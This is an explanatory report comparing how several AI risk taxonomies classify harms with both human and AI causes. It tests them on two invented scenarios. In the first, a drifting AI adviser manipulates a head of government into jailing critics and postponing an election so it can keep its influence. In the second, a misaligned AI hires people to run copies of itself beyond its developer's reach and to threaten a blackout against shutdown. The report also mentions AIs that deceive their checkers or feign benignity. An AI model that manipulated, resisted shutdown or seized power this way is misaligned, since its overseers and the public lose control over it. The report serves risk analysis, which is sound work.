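# How major AI risk taxonomies classify outcomes that mix human and AI control

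## Two scenarios that test a risk taxonomy

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into groups by a stated rule. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles such taxonomies, and the 2026 version of its database contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. Taxonomies usually separate harm that people cause with AI from harm that AI systems cause against people's wishes. Many also have groups for accidents and for harms that arise from competition between companies or states.

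Some outcomes have both human and AI causes. A president may sign orders that an AI system has shaped to serve its own goals, or an AI system may get people to do what it cannot do alone. Slattery and colleagues found that existing taxonomies rarely deal explicitly with risks from interactions between people and AI systems. So it is often unclear which category such an outcome belongs in, or whether a given taxonomy has one that fits.

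### What a taxonomy is for

One use of a risk taxonomy is to find overlooked risks. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of harms to whole societies, bases its method on the fault trees used in safety engineering. An engineer starts with the failure to avoid and divides its possible causes into branches step by step, checking at each step that the branches cover every possibility. A branch with nothing written under it suggests where to look for an overlooked risk.

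Taxonomies also help people choose remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, groups harms by the defences that would work against them, because stopping a malicious person takes different tools from stopping a malicious AI system. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could do something similar, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from what AI systems do. Misclassifying a risk can then lead to the wrong remedy, such as training the officials who use a model when the fault lies in the model itself.

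The remaining use of a taxonomy is to assign responsibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility for them, to find where intervention would work best.

Two properties of a scheme matter for mixed cases. A scheme is exclusive if each risk fits in at most one category, and exhaustive if every risk fits in at least one. Sorting people by birth year meets both conditions, but sorting them by nationality meets neither, because some people have two nationalities and others have none. A scheme can have both properties and still be useless, as in Critch and Russell's example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions.

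Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies cover a wide range of risks but let a risk fall into several groups, while others are short but leave risks out. A taxonomy with exclusive groups has to classify an outcome caused by both a person and an AI system under only one of those causes. The outcome can be listed under both if groups overlap, but the taxonomy may then give little help to someone who has to decide which cause to tackle first.

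### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power station. Some definitions, including Shah and colleagues', add that the use must go against the developer's intent. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend. For instance, the system might give answers that pass human checks even though it has information showing that they are wrong.

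An accident is harm that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues call accidents "mistakes" and give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single culprit. Critch and Russell point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

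Real cases seldom fit only one of these four terms. Grey and Segerie, who organise their work around three such groups, expect most real-world AI risks to be combinations. The two scenarios below are invented to combine categories, though parts of each already exist.

### The steered ruler

A head of government starts using an AI system in his private office to cope with paperwork. In the first year, it condenses the ministries' reports into a two-page morning briefing, though he still reads some of the reports. Later, when posts fall vacant, he asks it for names, and it proposes a deputy minister, a judge and a chief of police. By the third year, it also prepares security orders that specify which unit guards which building, whom the police should watch and which demonstrations to ban.

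The developer updates the system every few months, and over time the system undergoes goal drift, a gradual shift away from the goals it was built to pursue. No single update makes a change the staff would notice. By the sixth year the system works mainly to keep its place in the office and to widen the range of work that passes through it. Its briefings make its critics look dangerous, and its shortlists favour people who depend on it. The police are holding several journalists, and the government has postponed an election because of a threat the briefings exaggerated. The ruler signed every one of these orders. He occasionally strikes out a name or sends back a draft, and he sincerely believes that he makes the decisions.

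Researchers have described similar scenarios. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes one in which AI assistants manipulate their users emotionally, give them biased information and take over more and more of their decisions, until the assistants effectively control large corporations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on AI systems that companies run internally, argues that nobody might notice an AI system's growing power because it could look natural and even beneficial, since it might come about through thousands of small adjustments to how information flows and how people make decisions. A coup led by people is harder to mistake for a well-run organization. Both works discuss what could happen, and neither reports an actual case.

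*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, points to competition as a reason someone might hand over so much. Companies may feel compelled to give capable AI systems more tasks just to keep up with rivals. A government with rivals could plausibly feel the same pressure.

The scenario begins harmlessly, with the invented ruler taking routine advice from an AI system, and a real cabinet has already arranged to do the same. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates would give its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory seat in the Cabinet from January 2026. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the country approved an adviser system of 32 specialised AI assistants, which analyse policies and regulations,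 assess their impact and make recommendations. Neither report gives any sign of drift or steering.

The story as told leaves three facts open, and each of them can change its classification.

The scenario can vary in whether the ruler meant harm. In the version above, he is mostly just busy. In a darker version, he brought the system in to find and jail his opponents, and it did this as instructed for two years before its goals began to drift. The journalists are in prison in both versions, but a person set out to put them there only in the darker one.

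**The AI may or may not know that it is steering him.** It may keep a detailed picture of what he will and won't sign, and choose his reading accordingly. Or it may have no plan, and the slant may be a habit it learned because he gave better ratings to briefings that alarmed him and the updates reinforced whatever earned good ratings. His signature looks the same in both cases, but some definitions depend on the difference. Shah and colleagues call harm misalignment only when the system knowingly causes it.

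The system could have been built by a foreign company with thousands of ordinary customers, by the ruler's own security ministry, or by a dozen contractors who each supplied a piece. If the ministry built it, the developer and the user are the same government, so it is hard to say what using the system "against the developer's intent" would mean. If a dozen contractors built it, there may be no single developer whose intent could be used to judge whether the system was misused.

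A single scenario can have at least twelve versions, given two possible answers about the ruler, two about what the system knows and three possible builders. A taxonomy that classifies one version clearly may not classify another as well.

### The human proxies

In the second scenario, a misaligned AI system sets out to run copies of itself on computers that its developer cannot reach, and to gain the ability to black out a city if anyone tries to shut those copies down. It cannot sign a lease, move a server or sit on the board of an electricity company, so it needs people to do these things. The three variants differ in what those people know and want.

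In the first variant, they are paid workers who do not know who hired them. One rents a storage room, another collects a parcel, and a third plugs in some cables. Each job is harmless on its own. AI agents can already hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents search profiles of people, post tasks and pay on completion. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up. An agent there usually works for the company or developer that connected it.

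The workers also have no reliable way to tell whether an AI is acting by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 task offers on the same platform. In 300 of them the poster's type was listed as "human", including all 99 that came in through software channels instead of the website. A software channel does not prove that an AI was acting by itself, since a person can use one too.

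An AI system can also hire people for ongoing jobs. Good Morning America reported that an AI agent named Luna advertised a job at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to several, while the founders of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, only observed. The two people Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). Legally, then, they still have a human employer. The workers in the scenario might also have one on paper, but that employer wouldn't know what its agent was doing.

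The second variant replaces the workers with an ally who shares the harmful aim, such as an engineer at the electricity company who has his own reasons for wanting a blackout. He knows he is dealing with an AI system and helps it gladly. Shah and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

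In the third variant, the helper is a figurehead who chairs the city's electricity board and reads out decisions written by the AI system. People have publicly volunteered for roughly this role. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) profiles Victor Miller, who promised to govern Cheyenne, Wyoming, through a chatbot called VIC and to act as its "meat avatar". Officials let Miller run but kept VIC off the ballot. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* explains that listing the chatbot would have broken Wyoming law and confused voters. Lau and Asada reported for CNN that in 2025 Koki Okumura, the newly elected leader of the small Japanese party Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would lead the party and that he would be its assistant.

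Miller and Okumura told everyone what they were doing, and nothing suggests that either chatbot had aims of its own. The figurehead in the scenario may well keep quiet about the AI's role. He and the steered ruler both put their names to what an AI system wrote, but only the figurehead knows that he isn't deciding, and that difference matters for classification.

### The sorting questions

A sorting question is the question that a taxonomy uses to place a risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes seven dimensions along which risks can differ, so the possible questions are many. Four of them matter most for mixed cases:

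- **Who intended the harm?** The answer may be a person, an AI system, both or nobody. Chin notes that sorting by intent often comes down to two groups, accident and misuse.
- **Who built the system?** Critch and Russell begin here, by asking whether one unified group created the technology, and then go on to what its creators expected of it.
- **What kind of cause was at work?** Grey and Segerie choose between a person using AI as a tool, an AI system behaving in ways nobody wanted, and the effects of complex systems on one another.
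- **Who ends up with power?** This question looks at the result and can ignore how it came about.

If the system in the darker version of the steered ruler scenario knows what it is doing, the same case can be classified in two ways. Judged by who intended the harm, it belongs with other crimes that people commit with AI, because the ruler wanted his opponents in prison and got an AI system to help put them there. But the AI system holds the power by the sixth year, so a taxonomy based on who ends up in control would group the case with machine takeovers. The system chooses whom the ruler regards as an opponent, and a successor who read the same briefings would probably sign the same orders.

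The question about power is difficult because people mean different things by being in control and disagree about what counts as an AI takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. On that definition, the ruler still controls some things, such as which of three shortlisted candidates becomes deputy minister, but he has lost control of what his government is trying to do.

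They also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This fits the version in which the slant in the briefings is only a habit. The ruler no longer gets what he would have chosen with honest information, and probably no one else gets what they want either.

### Stated and inferred placement

Most taxonomies never mention a steered ruler or a set of human proxies, so where these scenarios belong usually has to be inferred from a taxonomy's definitions. This report calls such a classification an inferred placement, and one that appears in the taxonomy itself a stated placement.

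Shah and colleagues give the burnt-out transmission line as an example of a mistake. Suppose that a hospital's AI scheduler books two operations into one theatre because nobody told it that the other theatre had closed, and a patient dies waiting. Shah and colleagues do not discuss hospitals, but their definition implies that this is also a mistake, because the system caused harm directly without knowing that it would.

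An inferred placement is weaker evidence about a taxonomy than a stated one. The taxonomy's developers might reject the placement, or change the definition once they saw where it led. The placement also depends on facts that a short description can leave out. If the scheduler had a record that the theatre was closed but booked it anyway to keep its utilisation figures high, the same definitions would point to misalignment.

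## Accidents, misuse and structure: the three-way division of 2019 and its successors

By early 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal, and introduced the idea of structural risk from AI.

The two older terms in the 2019 division, misuse and accident, have loose definitions. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with a faked video meant to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misinterprets the road. This definition does not depend on what the system knows, so harm from a system that schemes against its developer also counts as an accident. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes it as common to class misalignment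 under accidents in this way.

### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the terms "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the system that went wrong or the person who misused the technology. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for offenders. The chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene further back.

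In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

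A technology can also contribute to harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. European railway timetables before the First World War interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a much larger war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

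AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles, the other state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, whether or not it was used in the fighting.

The structural perspective therefore covers both how AI changes the situation people act in, as in the nuclear example, and how that situation shapes the AI they build and use, as in the Uber case.

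Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the older views by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. In terms of misuse, the answer is a malicious person's motives or access, and in terms of accidents, it is an engineer's care or competence. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one such person behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

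### A way of looking or a third category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly treat structure as a perspective that analysts should add to the accident and misuse perspectives, although the article's full title, which ends with "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", makes it look like a third group. They apply the structural perspective to risks that "might look initially like straightforward cases of accidents or misuse". They call the Uber crash an accident and then use it to show why incentives matter. They also allow that some of their structural examples, such as the erosion of privacy, could be malicious.

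A few phrases in the 2019 paper suggest that structural risks are a separate category. It introduces the idea with harms that don't fit neatly into either accidents or misuse, and near the end it refers to "structural risks". But a mutually exclusive third category would exclude the Uber crash, so structure is better read as a way of looking at any risk. The case of the steered ruler can then count as misuse and also have structural causes.

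Later writers often treated the structural perspective as a category of risk anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites the article and lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "structural risk" for harms in which no single agent is at fault, so a case no longer counts as structural once one agent is found to be at fault.

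In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) calls structural risks a distinct category but also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He divides structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and feedback loops between the two, and he admits that it is hard to say which comes first. This division helps in tracing causes but is little help in deciding whether a given harm is structural.

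### The scenarios in the 2019 scheme

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss neither test scenario, so these placements are all inferred.

In the basic version of the steered ruler, the harm is an accident because nobody intended the AI system's behavior, whether the system plans its briefings or has only picked up a bad habit. In the darker version, the ruler uses the system for two years to jail his opponents, which is misuse. Once the drift begins, the case is also an accident.

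Even the busy ruler, who wishes nobody harm, might count as a misuser, because a head of government who lets a machine choose whom the police watch is arguably using AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not say how broadly they mean "unethical".

The structural perspective adds the question of why he handed over so much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". A ruler who thinks rival governments decide faster than his own could reason the same way about briefings and shortlists. If he resigned, a successor with the same rivals and paperwork would probably want a similar system. A developer who checked for drift between updates could still prevent much of the harm, so changing one agent's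 behaviour would matter a good deal. The case looks like an accident with structural causes, and in the darker version also like misuse.

The human proxies case counts as an accident in all three variants, because no developer wanted the system to plan a blackout. The definition requires only that the behaviour was unintended, though "accident" is an odd word for something an AI system planned in detail. The engineer who wants the blackout for his own reasons adds an element of misuse.

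In this scenario the machine acts through people, the reverse of ordinary misuse, so looking only at the last step before the harm works badly. That step may be taken by a worker who plugs in a cable and has done nothing wrong. A structural analysis would cover the hiring platform that made this possible and whatever pressure led the developer to release the system before testing it properly.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

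In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the older division more harshly. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction. Krueger argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In his view, hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

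He thinks both words hide this. "Misuse" suggests a bad actor who got exactly the outcome they wanted. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable and excuses the developers, although they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He later clarified that he objects mainly to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind taxonomy, replied that the words have the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, while "structural" sounds to him more like a problem that was no particular person's or organisation's fault. Krueger called this a good point and explained that he worried talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

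Ordinary usage of "accident" supports both sides. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Someone else replied that road-safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it seems to excuse drivers. Krueger's argument about incentives does not depend on the word, and it repeats Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about the last step in the causal chain.

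Byrnes still wanted a term for cases in which an AI system does things its designers never wanted, but he agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined two countries whose generals each use AI to win a war. Both systems do roughly what the generals want, and together they kill everyone. By his definitions, this is neither an accident nor misuse.

Rob Bensinger, another commenter, explicitly classified a case close to the darker version of the steered ruler. He would sort cases by whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI but fails to align it, Bensinger calls the result an accident, because what they wanted from the AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it.

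That rule only partly fits the invented ruler, because he gets what he wants for two years. By Bensinger's reasoning, the case becomes an accident only once the system stops serving him. The rule also depends on what the developers intended, and his government is the developer only if his own ministry built the system.

Krueger recommends an earlier post as a primer, Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which separates three ideas that people mix up:

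- **A perspective on any risk.** Someone looks for the incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do harm.
- **AI risks with structural causes.** Researchers who need publications might release a language model, for example, that other people then use for mass misinformation.
- **"Non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause.** AI might make it easier to coordinate a very large company, for example, and so lead to more monopolies.

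Both categories overlap with accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, since anyone can look at any risk that way. Krueger's claim about the large majority therefore makes sense only if structural risk is a category. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warn that its boundaries would be vague.

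Clarke and Whittlestone discuss stories about AI takeover in which competent people without bad intentions hand over more and more control because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily, and AI systems gradually gain control of the future. They say such a story is neither misuse nor an accident, because it needs no malice and no incompetence. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, it would be an accident if the systems behaved in unintended ways. The steered ruler can therefore count as an accident or not, depending on whether "accident" refers to the system's behaviour or to the incompetence of the people around it.

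Clarke later doubted the categories. He commented that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of these. Another comment under the post borrows a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A ruler who never compares his briefings with the ministries' reports might be negligent. If an aide had warned him that the briefings were slanted and he went on signing, he would be reckless. The scale describes the ruler's conduct better than a choice between "accident" and "misuse", but it does not classify what the AI system did.

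### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks

Grey and Segerie also use three groups, but theirs are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Accidents are no longer a separate group but one of five "risk amplifiers", along with race dynamics, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. These make the risks in all three groups more likely and more severe. Racing, for example, leaves less time for safety testing, so a misaligned system is more likely to reach users.

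Systemic risks come from the way AI becomes part of markets, governments and other complex systems. No single actor intends them, and they can occur even if every AI system works as designed. Grey and Segerie compare them to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many banks made individually reasonable choices that together threatened the whole financial system.

The two directions of the structural perspective fall in different parts of the scheme, although Grey and Segerie do not draw this comparison themselves. They class AI's effects on society as systemic risks and the pressures on the people who build AI as amplifiers. A pressure such as competition can then affect a case of misuse without changing the group it belongs to, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

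Indifference covers the cases Krueger was worried about. Ford calculated that lawsuits over the exploding fuel tanks of its Pinto car would cost less than a recall, and it kept selling the car. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from accidents, because the company knew of the danger, and from misuse, because it did not intend to hurt anyone. But since indifference is an amplifier, the resulting harm still has to be classified in one of the three groups.

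They classify concentration of power as a systemic risk. Companies can gain power through a loop in which more data makes better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. States gain it through AI surveillance and automated administration, in which algorithms process many regulatory and enforcement decisions without meaningful oversight.

Classifying surveillance as a systemic risk fits the definitions poorly, because governments usually install it on purpose, and Grey and Segerie name nation states among the actors who can misuse AI. They seem to call it systemic because the process sustains itself. Governments pay for better tools of control, and companies use the money and data to improve their products, which makes more control possible. A ruler's deliberate use of AI to crush his opponents could be classified as misuse, and the power he gains from it as a systemic risk.

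Grey and Segerie expect most risks to be combinations, and they admit that some do not fit clearly into any category. They say that risks from interaction between people and AI blend misalignment with systemic risk, and that misuse can enable misalignment. These remarks are the nearest they come to saying where the two scenarios belong.

### The scenarios in the 2025 scheme

The case of the busy ruler starts as what Grey and Segerie call enfeeblement, which they list under systemic risks. People hand task after task to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer tell when its advice is bad. Then the system's goals drift. The scheme sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, so the harm in the sixth year probably belongs under misalignment, though the system could do that much harm only because the office had come to depend on it.

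The version in which the system has no plan is harder to place. Grey and Segerie's main definition of misalignment includes unexpected behaviour that comes from training, which would cover briefings slanted out of habit. But their passage on accidents describes misalignment as a system knowingly acting against the developer's intent. Their example of an accident is an OpenAI training run in which someone reversed a sign in the code that scored the outputs of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it learned to be as offensive as possible. They call this an accident even though the model was pursuing something nobody wanted. The slanted briefings could also be an accident, in which case they would have an amplifier but no group.

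In the darker version, the first two years are plainly misuse. The period after the drift is harder to classify, because under the main definition misalignment occurs "despite good human intentions", and this ruler had none. Their abstract instead defines misalignment as AI pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever the developer intended, and the case easily fits that definition. They also write that misuse can enable misalignment, which suggests that they would accept both labels.

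The case with human proxies is easier to classify. An AI system made the plan and found the people, so it bears primary responsibility in all three variants, and the case is misalignment. The engineer who welcomes the blackout is malicious, but the system recruited him, whereas misuse requires a person to deploy the system to cause harm.

### The ruler without goal drift

All the placements so far assume that something went wrong inside the AI system. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), better known as "Gradual Disempowerment", describes how people could lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. *Systemic Risks*, a web chapter from CeSIA, the French centre where Grey and Segerie work, cites the paper in defining the systemic group.

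Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Machines could become more competitive than humans at almost everything people do for these institutions, including labour, decision making, art and companionship. The institutions would then lose their main reason to look after people, without anyone having decided on that outcome.

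In a state, this would affect both citizens and leaders. Once citizens' work has little economic value, the government has less incentive to put their interests first. Politicians might still officially make decisions but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The steered ruler could reach his sixth year this way without any drift, signing what the system drafted because human judgment had come to seem slow and risky by comparison.

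Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power, but finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and the top AI companies could, unless AI is misaligned, because there are only a few dozen of them and aligned AI assistants would tell them truthfully what was coming. The disagreement is much the same as the one over structure, because Davidson considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, but not an important risk of its own kind.

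Kulveit replied that the person officially in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king now has little say over what it collects or how the government spends it. He argued that if government AI systems are aligned to the state as a whole, people in office will end up rubber-stamping decisions. If the systems are aligned to a president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II.

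The historical objection is fair, but Kulveit's question of whom a system serves still matters for the ruler, who assumes that the system in his office serves him. It might instead faithfully serve the office, producing the briefings and orders that keep the government running whoever holds the post. Grey and Segerie's definitions would make this version purely systemic, because no one would have misused the system and it would have no fault to repair.

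Davidson's safeguard also fails in the original scenario, because the assistant that should warn the ruler is slanting his briefings. But that scenario involves misalignment, so it does not show that leaders can lose power without misalignment.

Davidson does find one version of the argument distinctive, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. The ruler whose briefings are slanted only out of habit is close to this case. Davidson doubts it would last, since people could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment, and the systems would either improve or turn out to be sabotaging the work. One commenter replied that competition might stop people from adopting a solution even after someone had found it. A government in that position would keep the flawed adviser because the safer one was slower.

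## Critch and Russell: sorting by who built the system and what they expected

TASRA, the 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell, sorts harms by accountability, which in practice means by who built the technology and what they expected of it. It leaves aside the facts about the AI system that earlier placements depended on heavily, such as whether the system behaved as its developer intended and whether it knew what it was doing.

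TASRA covers only harm to a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. A postponed election clearly qualifies, and a citywide blackout probably does too.

### The gap in an earlier taxonomy

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. His table has two rows, for before and after deployment, and four columns for the cause. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake. The environment may make it dangerous, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware, or the system may become dangerous independently, by modifying itself. If a hacker makes a medical system maximise cancer cases, that system belongs in the "on purpose" column of the after-deployment row.

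Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's table useful but not exhaustive, because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention. When several AI systems with different purposes interact, there may be no "creator's intent" to check. The criticism is mostly fair. Yampolskiy mentions groups of AI systems that are safe individually but become dangerous together. However, he puts them in a cell about self-improving AI, where the 2010 flash crash would fit poorly.

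Critch and Russell's summary of Yampolskiy's table omits its fourth column, which covers systems that become dangerous independently, and TASRA has no equivalent of that column. Yampolskiy's examples include an AI system that pretends to be benign for years, passes every test and waits to take over. The adviser that steers the ruler might fit in that column, or under mistakes if the developer's updates caused the drift. Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit more than one category.

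### Five questions and six types

Critch and Russell's fault tree starts with AI technology causing harm to a society. Five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators follow, and the first "no" determines the type of risk.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: "bigger than expected" |
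| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: "worse than expected" |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

Five yeses give Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with short stories. In the first Type 1 story, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people, and employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People rated likely to be arrested can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse, in a cycle that no single employer or police force caused.

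The name of Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", has a more exact meaning in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025). In that paper's example, two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, responsibility is diffused because both are responsible. Type 1 is looser, and also covers cases with so many contributors that it is hard to call any of them responsible.

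In a Type 2 story, a chatbot gives advice about stress. It does well in a six-month trial, and then more than half of people aged 20 to 30 start using it. The trial hadn't included whole groups of friends. When the bot advises everyone in a group to get some distance from their stressors, they leave their jobs or colleges together.

In a Type 3 story, a company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts their emails and explains its suggestions. People accept more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about the other person, so the feature learns to make them nervous, and distrust spreads through the population. The company wanted a large impact and expected it to be good.

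TASRA illustrates Type 4 with a company whose automated testing system learns to gain users by getting them to create problems for one another that only the company's product can solve. Some employees complain, but an outside auditor who can't make sense of the system finds no fault, and the company carries on. Grey and Segerie treat this kind of indifference as an amplifier of other risks, so the resulting harm has no group of its own. TASRA gives that harm its own type, which makes it easy to classify a company that knows of a danger and keeps selling.

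### Why Type 1 comes first

Critch and Russell call the tree exhaustive because every question has only two answers, and each answer leads either to a type or to another question. When Critch announced the paper online, he hoped it would make a case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. The types should also be mutually exclusive, since each set of answers leads to only one type, although Critch and Russell claim only that the tree is exhaustive.

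The last four questions make sense only if the creators share expectations. Suppose a dozen firms each build part of a system, and some foresee harm while others don't. There is then no single answer to whether "the creators" expected harm, so a tree that started with that question could not classify the case. The question about a unified group comes first to remove such cases. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive, which is the flaw they found in Yampolskiy's table.

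The hedge works, but it makes Type 1 a large and mixed category, which could also grow. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework that draws on published research and interviews, describes how even within one organisation, teams and levels of management share accountability until nobody in particular is answerable. With AI agents, the chain of accountability may keep changing indefinitely, because models train other models, agents start further agents and feedback from users changes the results. If that is right, the answer to the first question will increasingly be "no", and fewer cases will fall under the other types.

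Critch and Russell ask yes-or-no questions but set no threshold for a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk, so two careful people could answer differently about the same product. Chin lists the scheme among the broad overviews of catastrophic risk and considers the categories in that literature fairly subjective.

### The steered ruler in the tree

Critch and Russell don't discuss either test scenario, so the placements here are inferences unless otherwise noted. The steered ruler's placement depends mostly on who built his adviser.

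If a foreign company built the adviser and thought of it as a minor office tool, the case is Type 2. More plausibly, the company expected the adviser to change how governments work for the better, which makes the case Type 3. If its engineers had warned that the briefings could mislead a government and the company sold the system anyway, the case is Type 4.

If a security ministry built the system to find and jail the ruler's opponents, the case is Type 6. It is still Type 6 in the sixth year, when the system has more influence than the ministry over who counts as an opponent. Type 6 requires harmful intent as well as a state builder, because the question about intent comes before the one about states. If the ministry meant no harm and expected the system to greatly improve the government, the case is Type 3, just as it would be for a company. If a dozen contractors built the system with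 no lead developer, the case would probably be Type 1.

Goal drift doesn't change any of these placements, because the questions are about what the creators expected and intended, and drift is a change in the system. It also doesn't matter whether the adviser slants its briefings according to a plan or only out of habit. The outcome is Type 6 whether the state controls its instrument of repression or has come to be controlled by it.

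Drift can still affect the classification indirectly, by changing what the developer expects. Critch and Russell don't specify when the creators must have held their expectations, and this developer releases an update every few months. If the developer noticed the drift in the fourth year and shipped the next update unchanged, it would by then expect harm, and the case would arguably move from Type 3 to Type 4. If nobody noticed the drift, the case would stay in Type 3, even if the drift were just as bad.

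One of the paper's stories, "The Corrupt Mediator", comes close to this scenario. A company called Mediation.AI sells software for settling disputes between large institutions, and many governments use it to negotiate laws and treaties with their neighbours. The company treats frequent use as a sign of good performance, so the software learns to do whatever keeps people using it. It settles short-term disputes, which pleases the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments grow more complicated. The governments come to depend on the software for foreign affairs. Trade declines over many years, and wars become more frequent.

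Critch and Russell place this story under Type 3. Nothing in the story suggests that the mediator plans to make governments dependent on it. This placement supports putting the steered ruler under Type 3 too, at least when a well-meaning company built the adviser and the slant is only a habit.

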